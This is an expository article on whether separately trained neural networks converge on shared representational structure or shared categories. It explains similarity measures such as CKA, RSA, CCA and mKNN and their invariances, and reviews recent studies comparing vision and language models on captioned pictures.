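# Do neural networks converge on shared structure or on shared categories?

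## Shared relations and shared categories

Separately trained neural networks often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. If one image model places two photographs close together, another image model probably does too, and a language model given only the captions does so to some degree. Some researchers take this as a sign that AI systems are converging on a single model of the world. Others go further and hope that the concepts inside AI systems will turn out to be roughly the ones people already use. But the measurements compare relations among inputs, so concluding that the concepts are shared requires a further argument.

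### Representations and similarity tables

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's output. The list a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, a few thousand numbers fix a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions, where distances and angles work in the same way. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the representations of many inputs into one grid, with a row for each input and a column for each unit (artificial neuron) in the layer.

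Within one network, the distances between vectors are meaningful. In a language model, the vector for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). The raw numbers can't be usefully compared between two networks, even if both were trained with the same algorithm on the same dataset, because unit 17 in one has no particular connection to unit 17 in the other. As Ramidi and Scharp point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), training starts from random numbers, so the vector for "cat" points in different directions after different runs, but its relations to everything else are preserved.

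So researchers compare networks indirectly. They feed the same inputs to both networks, record for each network how similar its representations of every pair of inputs are, and then compare the two tables of similarities. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call such a table a kernel and fill it with inner products, each computed by multiplying two representations entry by entry and adding up the results. The table has one row and one column per input, however many units the network has, so any two networks can be compared. Even a vision model and a language model can be compared using captioned pictures, with one table for the similarities among the pictures and the other for those among the captions. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described the method to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

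### Agreement up to a transformation

A toy example shows which differences between representations such tables reflect and which they don't. Suppose a layer has two units and receives three inputs. The table below gives the three representations as points, then the same points rotated by 90 degrees, then the original points with each second coordinate multiplied by four.

| | Original | Quarter turn | Second number × 4 |
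|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| wolf | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (2, 8) |
| jellyfish | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 8) |
| distance, wolf to dog | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| distance, wolf to jellyfish | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The quarter turn changes every representation but preserves all distances and inner products. The list (−1, 2) represents a jellyfish before the turn and a dog after it, yet the two similarity tables are identical. Two networks related this way agree "up to a rotation", meaning that some rotation maps one set of points exactly onto the other.

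The stretch in the last column is also reversible, so it destroys no information, but it makes the jellyfish the wolf's nearest neighbour. Two networks related in this way agree up to an invertible linear transformation. This is a much weaker kind of agreement, because the transformation can change which points are near each other. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of transformations that researchers commonly ignore when they compare networks. Reordering the units, rotating and reflecting all preserve distances and angles. Scaling everything by one factor preserves angles and the ratios between distances, and shifting every point by the same amount preserves distances. General linear transformations, and affine ones, which add a shift, can change both distances and angles.

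The claim that these models share structure therefore means little until one specifies the family of transformations, and the right family depends on the case. If each axis already has a meaning, as in word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", even a rotation discards information. The choice of relations to compare also matters. Distance geometry is the full set of distances or inner products, up to overall scale. Neighbour relations include only which inputs lie nearest to which, so two networks can agree on them while differing considerably on how far apart the inputs are.

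### Two hypotheses about convergence

The platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues holds that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that a photograph and its caption record the same event, so a network that models either kind of record well enough will end up modelling whatever produced both. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on the wall.

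Huh and colleagues claim more than that all successful networks resemble one another, a possibility they call the "Anna Karenina scenario" after an earlier paper. They add that the shared representation reflects the world behind the data. Their main evidence is that the better language models were at modelling language, the more closely their representations matched those of vision models on captioned Wikipedia pictures. In the idealised world they analyse mathematically, networks converge on a similarity table, in which the entry for two events is how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.

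Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away. For example, predicting how a box of gas will push on a piston requires only a few quantities, such as volume and temperature, and not the path of every molecule. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls such compact summaries abstractions. His natural abstraction hypothesis, stated in the Topos Institute slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind and that a wide range of learning systems will converge on approximately the same ones.

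If Wentworth is right, an advanced AI system should contain something close to the human concepts of a tree or a person, and researchers could hope to find them there. Evidence for the platonic hypothesis does not necessarily support this one, because Wentworth's hypothesis concerns concepts, including human ones, while the evidence of Huh and colleagues concerns tables of similarities. Similarly, maps of one country can show the same towns close together, even if one has north at the top and another has east, but one may show counties, another dioceses and another no borders at all.

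### What "the same categories" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people use "the same categories" for at least three things.

Sharing categories can mean sharing a partition, which is a division of inputs into groups. Two models share a partition if they group the same pictures together, whatever the groups are called. Getting a partition from a cloud of points requires an added rule, such as a cut-off distance or a number of clusters, and different rules can give different groups from the same points.

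It can mean the same features, where a feature is a single unit or direction that researchers treat as standing for one thing. In the toy case, the first unit originally gives dog and wolf the value 2 and the jellyfish −1, so it looks like a unit for canines. After the quarter turn, it gives wolf and jellyfish the same value and sets the dog apart. The units of the two networks can still be matched, because a quarter turn only swaps them and flips a sign. A turn of thirty degrees would blend them, so that no unit in one network matched a unit in the other. The similarity tables would still be identical, and any grouping based on distance would be the same, so matching tables don't show that two networks share features. Shared features do occur in practice. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues on "Rosetta Neurons", which are units in different vision models that respond to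 the same visual patterns.

"Shared categories" can also mean the categories humans use, like dog, truck or justice. Models could group inputs in the same way even if no language has a word for the groups. Even when a group looks familiar, it may be unclear what it represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose some internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with the occasional error, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and the correlations fit both answers. Finding the same pattern in a second network does not help, because the same question applies to that network. Landau and Keren conclude that one has to look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

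Categorical convergence means growing agreement between models on discrete units. It is a different claim for partitions, features and human categories, and evidence for one claim can be quite weak evidence for another.

### Available and in use

Researchers often look for a category with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's representations, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the category can be extracted from the representations, but the network itself may not rely on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later computation. The probe may also simply memorise individual words, so researchers also run probes on random labels as a control, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language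 Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, one has to intervene on the representation. Elazar and colleagues, whose work that paper describes, located the direction the probe uses, removed it from the representation, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

The information a probe can read from a model can differ greatly from the information the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment limited to trials on which a language model had answered wrongly. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The researchers broke the probe down into features with a sparse autoencoder,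 a tool that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to each. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the first list and 1% for random features.

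So a probe for "true" that works in two models doesn't show that either model uses the category. It is also limited as evidence of convergence, because the category comes from the person who supplies the labels for training the probe. The probe's success shows that the representation can be divided along that line, but many other lines might have worked as well.

### The structural reading

The structural reading of the evidence accepts structural convergence, meaning that as networks become more capable, they increasingly agree on relations among inputs, up to some stated class of transformations. It holds that the same evidence does not support categorical convergence, whether on partitions, features or human categories, but it leaves open the possibility that networks share categories.

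*Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes close to this position. It accepts the observed convergence but describes the mathematics of the platonic hypothesis as "purely relational" and the Platonic framing as an addition to it. Ramidi and Scharp also accept a shared relational structure but reject the Platonic conclusion. They suggest that the structure might come from the learning algorithms, the way human brains process information, or conditions particular to Earth.

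Both parts are in dispute. Phillip Isola, senior author on the platonic hypothesis paper, told Quanta Magazine that half the field finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) challenges the claim of structural convergence. It compared language models by centered kernel alignment, or CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for the agreement between two similarity tables. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, and the paper concludes that learning drives representations apart. This is a problem for anyone who attributes a high CKA score to learning. It is a weaker objection to comparisons between pictures and captions, because the raw inputs have so little in common that a shared architecture alone could hardly produce the agreement.

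Other critics accept that there is some convergence but disagree about how much. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the similarity scores for the agreement that large networks reach by chance. They found that neighbour relations still matched across models, but most of the evidence for a shared distance geometry disappeared. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models also agree beyond local neighbourhoods, in how a whole set of inputs is linked together, but that distances converge much more weakly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced part of the disagreement to the correction and consider it an open question whether models converge on global geometry.

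LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved that certain separately trained models learn the same representation up to a single rotation, which is about as strong as structural convergence gets. These models learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another, and the exact result requires each training pair to consist of two observations of the same scene.

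The dispute over categories is less developed, and some of the evidence is surprising. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report that image and text models agree "at a categorical level" but arrange the fine detail within each category differently. This appears to be almost the reverse of the structural reading, since the models share categories but not many of the relations. However, the categories in the main test were the labelled classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The researchers averaged each model's representations within each class and compared the relative positions of those averages. The result is good evidence that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout, but weaker evidence that either model draws the class boundaries, because the labels had already set them.

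*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. Hebart broke down the similarity structure of 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each one reappeared. The dimensions that recurred across models were easier for people to interpret than those peculiar to one model, and models with more of the recurring dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better. This looks like convergence on features that mean something to people. However, the method allows no negative values, which rules out many of the rotations a similarity table would otherwise permit, so some of the agreement on axes may come from the method. The networks' own units also need not line up with the dimensions it extracts.

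## What similarity scores preserve and what they discard

Researchers have more than thirty similarity scores, and many give different numbers for the same pair of networks, according to Williams (2025) in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*. Much of the disagreement comes from the scores' invariances, the changes to a representation that don't affect a given score. These invariances also limit what a high score can show.

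### Six scores and their invariances

Let X be one network's grid of representations, with inputs as rows and units as columns, and let Y be the other network's grid for the same inputs. Researchers usually first subtract each column's average, so that shifting every row by the same amount makes no difference. The product XᵀY is a table with one entry for each pair of units, one from X and one from Y. Each entry is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two units' values. The size of a table, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

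Linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² divided by ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖. It compares the two networks' units and also their similarity tables. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that ‖XᵀY‖² equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two networks' tables of inner products. So CKA is high when the pairs of inputs with large inner products in one network also have large ones in the other.

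Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists of distances, often using only their rank order. Although RSA and CKA have separate literatures, Williams showed that RSA with squared distances is identical to linear CKA when one centres the distance tables and compares them as CKA does. This result does not cover the rank-order version of RSA.

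The Procrustes distance measures the gap that remains between two clouds of points after rotating and reflecting one to bring it as close as possible to the other. A distance of zero means that the two clouds then match perfectly.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows far more freedom in matching two networks. It finds a direction in each network such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common score is the average squared correlation. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change this score, because the search already covers every direction. Two popular variants lack this invariance. SVCCA drops the directions along which inputs vary little, so a linear map can change the score by changing which directions it keeps.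 PWCCA weights each correlation by how much its direction overlaps with individual units, so even a rotation can change the score.

A linear regression fit measures how much of the variation in X the best linear map from Y can predict. mKNN is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common.

| Score | Formula | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
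|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖) | no effect | no effect | can change it |
| RSA (straight-line distance, ranks) | rank correlation of the two lists of distances | no effect | no effect | can change it |
| Procrustes distance | smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q | no effect | changes it, unless one first scales both clouds to the same size | can change it |
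| CCA | average squared canonical correlation | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Linear regression fit | 1 − smallest ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² over all matrices B | no effect | no effect | no effect on the Y side only |
| mKNN | average of (shared neighbours ÷ k) | no effect | no effect | can change it |

### Four points, six scores

Suppose model A has two units and places a cat at (1, 0), a dog at (0.8, 0.6), a car at (−1, 0) and a truck at (−0.8, −0.6). Its first unit is positive for the animals and negative for the vehicles, so it looks like an animal detector.

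Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, with the cat at (0, 1), the dog at (−0.6, 0.8), the car at (0, −1) and the truck at (0.6, −0.8). Rotation preserves every distance, so the CKA between A and B is 1. But B's first unit outputs 0 for both the cat and the car, so it doesn't separate animals from vehicles as A's first unit does.

Model C is model A with the second coordinate multiplied by four, which moves the dog to (0.8, 2.4) and the truck to (−0.8, −2.4). A linear map fits C to A perfectly by dividing the second coordinate by four, but their CKA is lower than 1. The entries of XᵀY are 3.28, 3.84, 0.96 and 2.88, and their squares add up to 34.72. The squared entries of XᵀX add up to 13.12, and those of YᵀY to 172.96. CKA is therefore 34.72 / √(13.12 × 172.96), or about 0.73.

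Some nearest neighbours change too. The cat is 2 from the car in both A and C, but its distance from the dog grows from 0.63 in A to 2.41 in C, so its nearest neighbour switches from the dog to the car. The car's nearest neighbour switches from the truck to the cat, while the dog and the truck keep theirs.

| Score | A and B (quarter turn) | A and C (stretch) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.73 |
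| RSA | 1 | 0.25 |
| Procrustes distance, both clouds scaled to size 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression fit | 1 | 1 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Comparing A with C would show perfect agreement under CCA but rather little under RSA. Both results would be correct, but the meaning of "shared structure" depends on the measure. A perfect CKA score means the same distances up to scale, a perfect mKNN score means the same nearest neighbours, and a perfect CCA score means the same information up to a linear transformation.

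Shi and colleagues rank some of these meanings by strength: the distances up to scale determine the order of all the distances, which in turn determines each input's nearest neighbours. The reverse implications don't hold. A change that alters the ratios between distances but keeps their order leaves mKNN at 1 and can still lower CKA. Agreement up to a linear map doesn't fit into this ranking, because A and C match perfectly under a linear map but have different nearest neighbours.

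The gap between neighbour relations and distance geometry is wide for mKNN at one small k, but it narrows when the comparison includes neighbours at every range. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring two networks by the share of comparisons of the form "the cat is closer to the dog than to the car" on which they agree. Between A and C the share is two thirds, and for unrelated networks it would be about a half. The paper proves that the share reaches 1 exactly when mKNN is 1 for every k at which disagreement is possible. It also cites an older result that, under suitable conditions and with enough points, such comparisons determine the whole arrangement up to rotation and scale.

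A regression score depends on which network is being predicted. If model D has a single unit that copies A's first coordinate, the best linear prediction of A from D captures 89% of the variation in A. The best prediction of C from D captures only 53%, because the stretch has enlarged the part that D mostly misses. Yet A and C both predict D perfectly. A report that one network "linearly predicts" another therefore needs to include the direction.

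### What an invariance rules out

Klabunde and colleagues note that a measure cannot distinguish representations that are equivalent under the transformations it ignores. Its score therefore cannot be evidence about anything those transformations change. For instance, no CKA score can show that two networks' first units respond to the same things.

The principle applies to a score taken alone, and further premises can sometimes support a stronger conclusion. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every unit in the earlier layer, then the individual units in that layer must also match, up to reordering and rescaling. The proof depends on the step between the layers, where a common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. This puts a kink in the values passed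 on, and a linear map cannot smooth out a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must line up. A perfect linear fit at one layer would not establish this conclusion, because the proof needs both layers and the premise about the task.

Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity score should ignore. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued that it should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo one. Multiplying a layer's representations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse matrix leaves the network's output unchanged.

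Kornblith and colleagues object that similarity scores unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as CCA, break down in wide layers. When a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, such a map can turn almost any set of representations into any other, so the score is the same whatever the networks have learned. They add that how much representations vary along each direction is also informative. Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on the directions of greatest variation, and scores like CCA discard this agreement.

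A similarity score that ignores linear maps makes sense for studying what information a later layer could extract, given plenty of inputs, but not for studying which inputs a network treats as alike, because a linear map can make a car the nearest neighbour of a cat.

### Partitions can survive when axes do not

These scores have some bearing on shared categories, because a transformation can scramble the units and still leave many partitions intact.

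Suppose a readout takes a weighted sum of a network's unit activations and classifies an input as an animal if the sum is positive. In model A, weights of 1 and 1 give sums of 1 and 1.4 for the animals, and −1 and −1.4 for the vehicles. In model C, weights of 1 and 0.25 give the same sums, because the smaller weight cancels the stretch. Adjusting the weights can compensate for any invertible linear map in this way. So if a linear boundary separates two groups in one network, a linear boundary also separates them in any network whose activations are related to the first network's by such a map.

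*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) extends this to groups that overlap. Suppose a flat cut must keep all the animals on one side. Shifting all the points, or applying any linear map that doesn't collapse a dimension, leaves the smallest possible number of vehicles on the animals' side unchanged.

The invariances of CCA and regression therefore weaken the case for shared axes, but not directly the case for shared partitions. If an invertible linear map fits perfectly, any division of the inputs by a hyperplane in one network can also be made by a hyperplane in the other. But the fit doesn't single out any one of these divisions. In model A, for example, a straight line can also separate the dog and car from the cat and truck.

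Groupings based on closeness change more easily. A rule that first joins the two closest points would join two animals or two vehicles in A, but the cat and the car in C. This difference could not occur if the CKA were exactly 1.

Real networks never score exactly 1, and a score close to 1 does not guarantee that a linear boundary can separate the same groups of inputs in both models. Suppose model A gains a third unit that outputs 0.1 for the cat and the car and −0.1 for the dog and the truck. A plane can now separate the cat and the car from the dog and the truck. No straight line could do so in the original model, because the line from cat to car crosses the line from dog to truck. Yet the CKA between the two versions is 0.9999, and every input keeps its neighbours in the same order, because the new unit varies too little to change the distances much.

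*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which Ding and colleagues removed the directions along which a trained network's representations varied least. Probes became significantly less accurate, but CKA barely changed. Two networks could therefore have a very high CKA even if only one of them supports a particular category.

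### How easily CKA moves

Conversely, CKA can fall sharply while the partition stays the same. Davari and colleagues analysed what happens when some of the points move a long way in one direction and the rest stay in place. As the distance grows, the CKA between the old and new arrangements approaches a fixed limit, which can be very low. They showed that, for some directions, the same flat cut still separates the two groups with the same margin.

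One test of CKA used 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a neighbouring cube. Sliding the second cube away as a block changed nothing within either cube and kept the two separate, but CKA between the original and shifted points soon dropped below 0.2. A second test used a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and moved points only in directions that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

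A single outlier can lower CKA sharply. In model A, moving the cat far away while leaving the other three points in place brings CKA down towards 0.37. With tens of thousands of inputs, the limit is close to zero, although the outlier has to move a long way to approach it.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network so that the CKA values between its layers formed patterns they chose, including a Christmas tree. The original network was 85.9% accurate, and the retrained ones stayed above 85%.

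They do not conclude that researchers should abandon CKA, and they accept that many applications may never run into the problematic transformations. Results from deliberate manipulation, in particular, are weak evidence about ordinary training. Outliers are a more practical worry, since Nguyen and colleagues had already traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how CKA can also be too high by chance, approaching 1 for unrelated data when units greatly outnumber inputs.

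Scores based on order are much harder to distort. Corrupting one input out of 10,000 can shift Soares and colleagues' comparison score by at most 0.0003, because only 0.03% of the comparisons involve that input. But the score doesn't measure distance, so an analyst who wants to know whether an outlier is real will need a different score.

### Similarity as agreement between readouts

The scores can also be interpreted as measuring agreement between linear readouts, which brings them closer to the question of categories. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) start from a target that assigns a number to each input. For each network, they find the linear readout that best matches the target, with a penalty on large weights, and then measure how well the two readouts agree. Averaging this agreement over random targets,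 with uncorrelated numbers for different inputs, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1 gives exactly linear CKA. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights gives the CCA score.

With the simplest penalty, the best readout from X is XXᵀz divided by the number of inputs, where z is the target and XXᵀ is the table of inner products between inputs. Multiplying the two networks' readouts together and averaging over all targets leaves only the overlap between their tables, which is what CKA measures.

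A high CKA is evidence that the networks support similar readouts on average, which favours the view that networks with similar geometry make similar information available. But the average is taken over arbitrary assignments of numbers to inputs, and hardly any of these correspond to a category that a person or a network would use.

The penalty on large weights also helps keep CKA high. In the three-unit version of model A, the best readout for "cat and car against dog and truck" is only 0.01 in size, because a strong signal would require large weights. In the two-unit version it is zero. The two versions disagree completely on that target, but this adds almost nothing to the average, so CKA stays at 0.9999.

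A readout can also get the category right when its amounts are wrong. If the target is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, model A's readout for the cat, dog, car and truck is 0.9, 0.9, −0.9 and −0.9, and model C's is 0.9, 3.6, −0.9 and −3.6. On Harvey and colleagues' measure, rescaled in the same way as CKA, the two readouts' agreement is 0.86, but a classifier that used only the sign would sort all four inputs correctly in both models. Harvey and colleagues studied readouts that predict amounts and left the extension to classifiers for future work.

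They also show that if the Procrustes distance between two networks is small, after suitable normalisation, the networks' readouts must be close on average. But readouts can be close on average even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the networks' similarity tables differ in many dimensions at once, so the Procrustes distance is the stricter test. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study a relative of CKA that measures the average difference between readouts directly. They prove that one can estimate the square of this distance without bias from a limited sample of inputs and units, which is impossible for CKA.

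Averaging over thousands of meaningless targets may be the wrong way to compare how two networks represent a particular category. Harvey and colleagues' measure also works for a single chosen target, and they suggest using it that way to test specific hypotheses. A researcher could use it to test whether two networks distinguish animals from vehicles in similar ways, but the researcher would still be choosing the categories, as with a probe.

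## Which relations converge in trained models

Between 2024 and October 2026, five papers measured how similarly vision models and language models represent captioned pictures. The papers used many of the same models and often the same pictures, but reached different conclusions about which relations converge. Much of the disagreement comes from which score, layers and number of inputs the researchers chose, and how they corrected for chance.

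### Pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to 17 vision models, and the pictures' captions to language models from three families released in 2022 and 2023 (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). They scored each pair of vision and language models by mKNN with k = 10, comparing an item's ten nearest pictures in the vision model with its ten nearest captions in the language model. Nobody knew in advance which layers of the two models should correspond, so they compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

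Agreement between vision and language models rose roughly linearly with the language model's skill at predicting web text. It was also higher for better vision models. CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures to captions, showed higher agreement, which fell after further training on the labelled classes of ImageNet.

The scores reached only 0.16, though, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

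"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA, which showed only a "very weak trend", even among models of the same kind. The paper preferred mKNN because CKA covers every pair of inputs, including pairs as unrelated as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact similarity may not matter. That is a sensible reason, but mKNN tests less than the hypothesis claims. In the paper's idealised world, networks converge on a whole similarity table, which fixes every distance, whereas a high mKNN score shows only that the models agree on which inputs are nearest.

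### Agreement by chance

Gröger and colleagues argued that some similarity scores rose partly because the models were larger. Larger models tend to have more units per layer and more layers, and both can raise a score even when two models have nothing in common.

Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. If two unrelated networks each have d units with equal variance, the squared correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other averages about 1/n over n inputs. There are d² such pairs, so these chance correlations add up to about d²/n. CKA divides this sum by the size of each network's table of correlations between its own units, which is roughly √d for each network. The resulting chance score is about d/n when n is much larger than d. With 100 units and 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.1, and doubling the number of units nearly doubles it.

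The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), however wide the networks are. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01.

Deeper models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match, which raises the highest score expected by chance. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 100. In simulations with random layers, the highest CKA was systematically larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

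The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose works for any similarity score:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and use the same shuffle at every layer.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, exactly as with the real captions.
3. Repeat this many times (200 times in the simulations).
4. Put the real score among the shuffled ones and take as the threshold the value that only 5% of them exceed.
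5. Set any score below the threshold to 0, and rescale the rest so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25.

They applied this calibration to the same 1,024 captioned pictures and to 204 pairs of models, each pairing one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85.

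A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the contrast with mKNN is large. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs very close together, and found no agreement after calibration. So the models seemed to share the same neighbours for each input, but not the distances between them. The same contrast appeared when they compared language models with the larger video models they tested.

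The Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relations. Models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, so this is a weaker version of the platonic hypothesis and doesn't contradict it. The paper proposing it adds that similarity has no natural scale, so calibrated comparisons can show whether there is evidence of convergence but cannot prove it.

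### How local is a neighbourhood?

Koepke and colleagues questioned whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 are local in any strong sense. In such a small collection, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car may be only loosely related because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same model of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they don't correspond to the same picture.

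To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. The main comparison was between DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. Between the original collection and one of 15 million items, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

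The scores held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at one neighbour for every hundred items. That is about ten neighbours in the original collection and 150,000 among 15 million items. Among a million items, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 10,000 neighbours, but no longer on the nearest ten.

The "local" relations that survived calibration are therefore relations to the nearest 1% of a collection, a fairly broad neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues suggest that this local agreement and the global agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap. In a dense collection, a rule that grouped each item with its closest few neighbours would produce mostly different categories in the two models, while a rule that drew a few broad categories might not.

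Shi and colleagues object that the collapse is at least partly a matter of scale. With k fixed, each input's nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the score measures finer-grained agreement. They measured how quickly agreement falls using 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from the COCO collection. Each doubling of the collection cut the typical mKNN by about a third between vision and language models and by about 14% between two vision models, while chance agreement halves. Between language models that differed only in their random seeds, mKNN hardly fell.

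The objection is right about the mechanism, but the main finding still holds. Two models with the same fine structure would keep matching however dense the collection became. As density increases, agreement between vision and language models falls, while language models trained from different seeds continue to agree as much as before.

The absolute size of the scores also depends on choices that have little to do with the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues found that using the last layer of the vision models instead of a middle one typically multiplied their mKNN scores with language models by 2.8. When they paired DINOv2 with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, and averaged five captions for each picture, the score reached about 0.43 for the nearest 1% of 10,000 pictures. The 0.16 reported in 2024 therefore understates how far vision and text models can agree on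 broad neighbourhoods, although the last-layer scores also fell as the collection grew.

### Newer models and richer captions

The original trend came from language models that are now several years old. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 55 language models, including newer ones, and checked whether the line fitted to the old models predicted the scores of the stronger new ones. When they measured ability by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted those scores less accurately than guessing the new models' average, and agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. When they measured ability by text prediction or everyday common sense, the trend partly continued.

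The levelling off could reflect a limit in the vision model, which stayed the same throughout. It appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody has tested what happens when both models improve together.

Short captions could also limit agreement, because they omit most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions increased agreement. Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement rose with caption length but leveled off between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of that level by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA, which compares the order of all the distances.

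RSA between vision and language models peaked at 0.75 when the comparison used only the three directions along which the representations varied most, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Adding those directions kept improving each model's match with its own full representation, so they were not just noise.

One result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that vision and language models share only a coarse layout. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling. For the layout of the class averages, RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to how well vision models agree with each other, the two kinds of model therefore agreed about as well within classes as they did on the layout of the classes.

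A further test used pictures with several captions and captions with several pictures. Adding more of either lowered mKNN, but Koepke and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the score. When one caption has a dozen pictures, each picture's nearest neighbours are likely to be the other pictures with that caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours have to be other captions.

### Links across the whole collection

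You et al. noticed that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN considers only which inputs are neighbours within small neighbourhoods, whereas CKA considers how far apart inputs are across the whole collection. To separate these two differences, they needed a score that covers the whole collection but, like mKNN, ignores how far apart inputs are.

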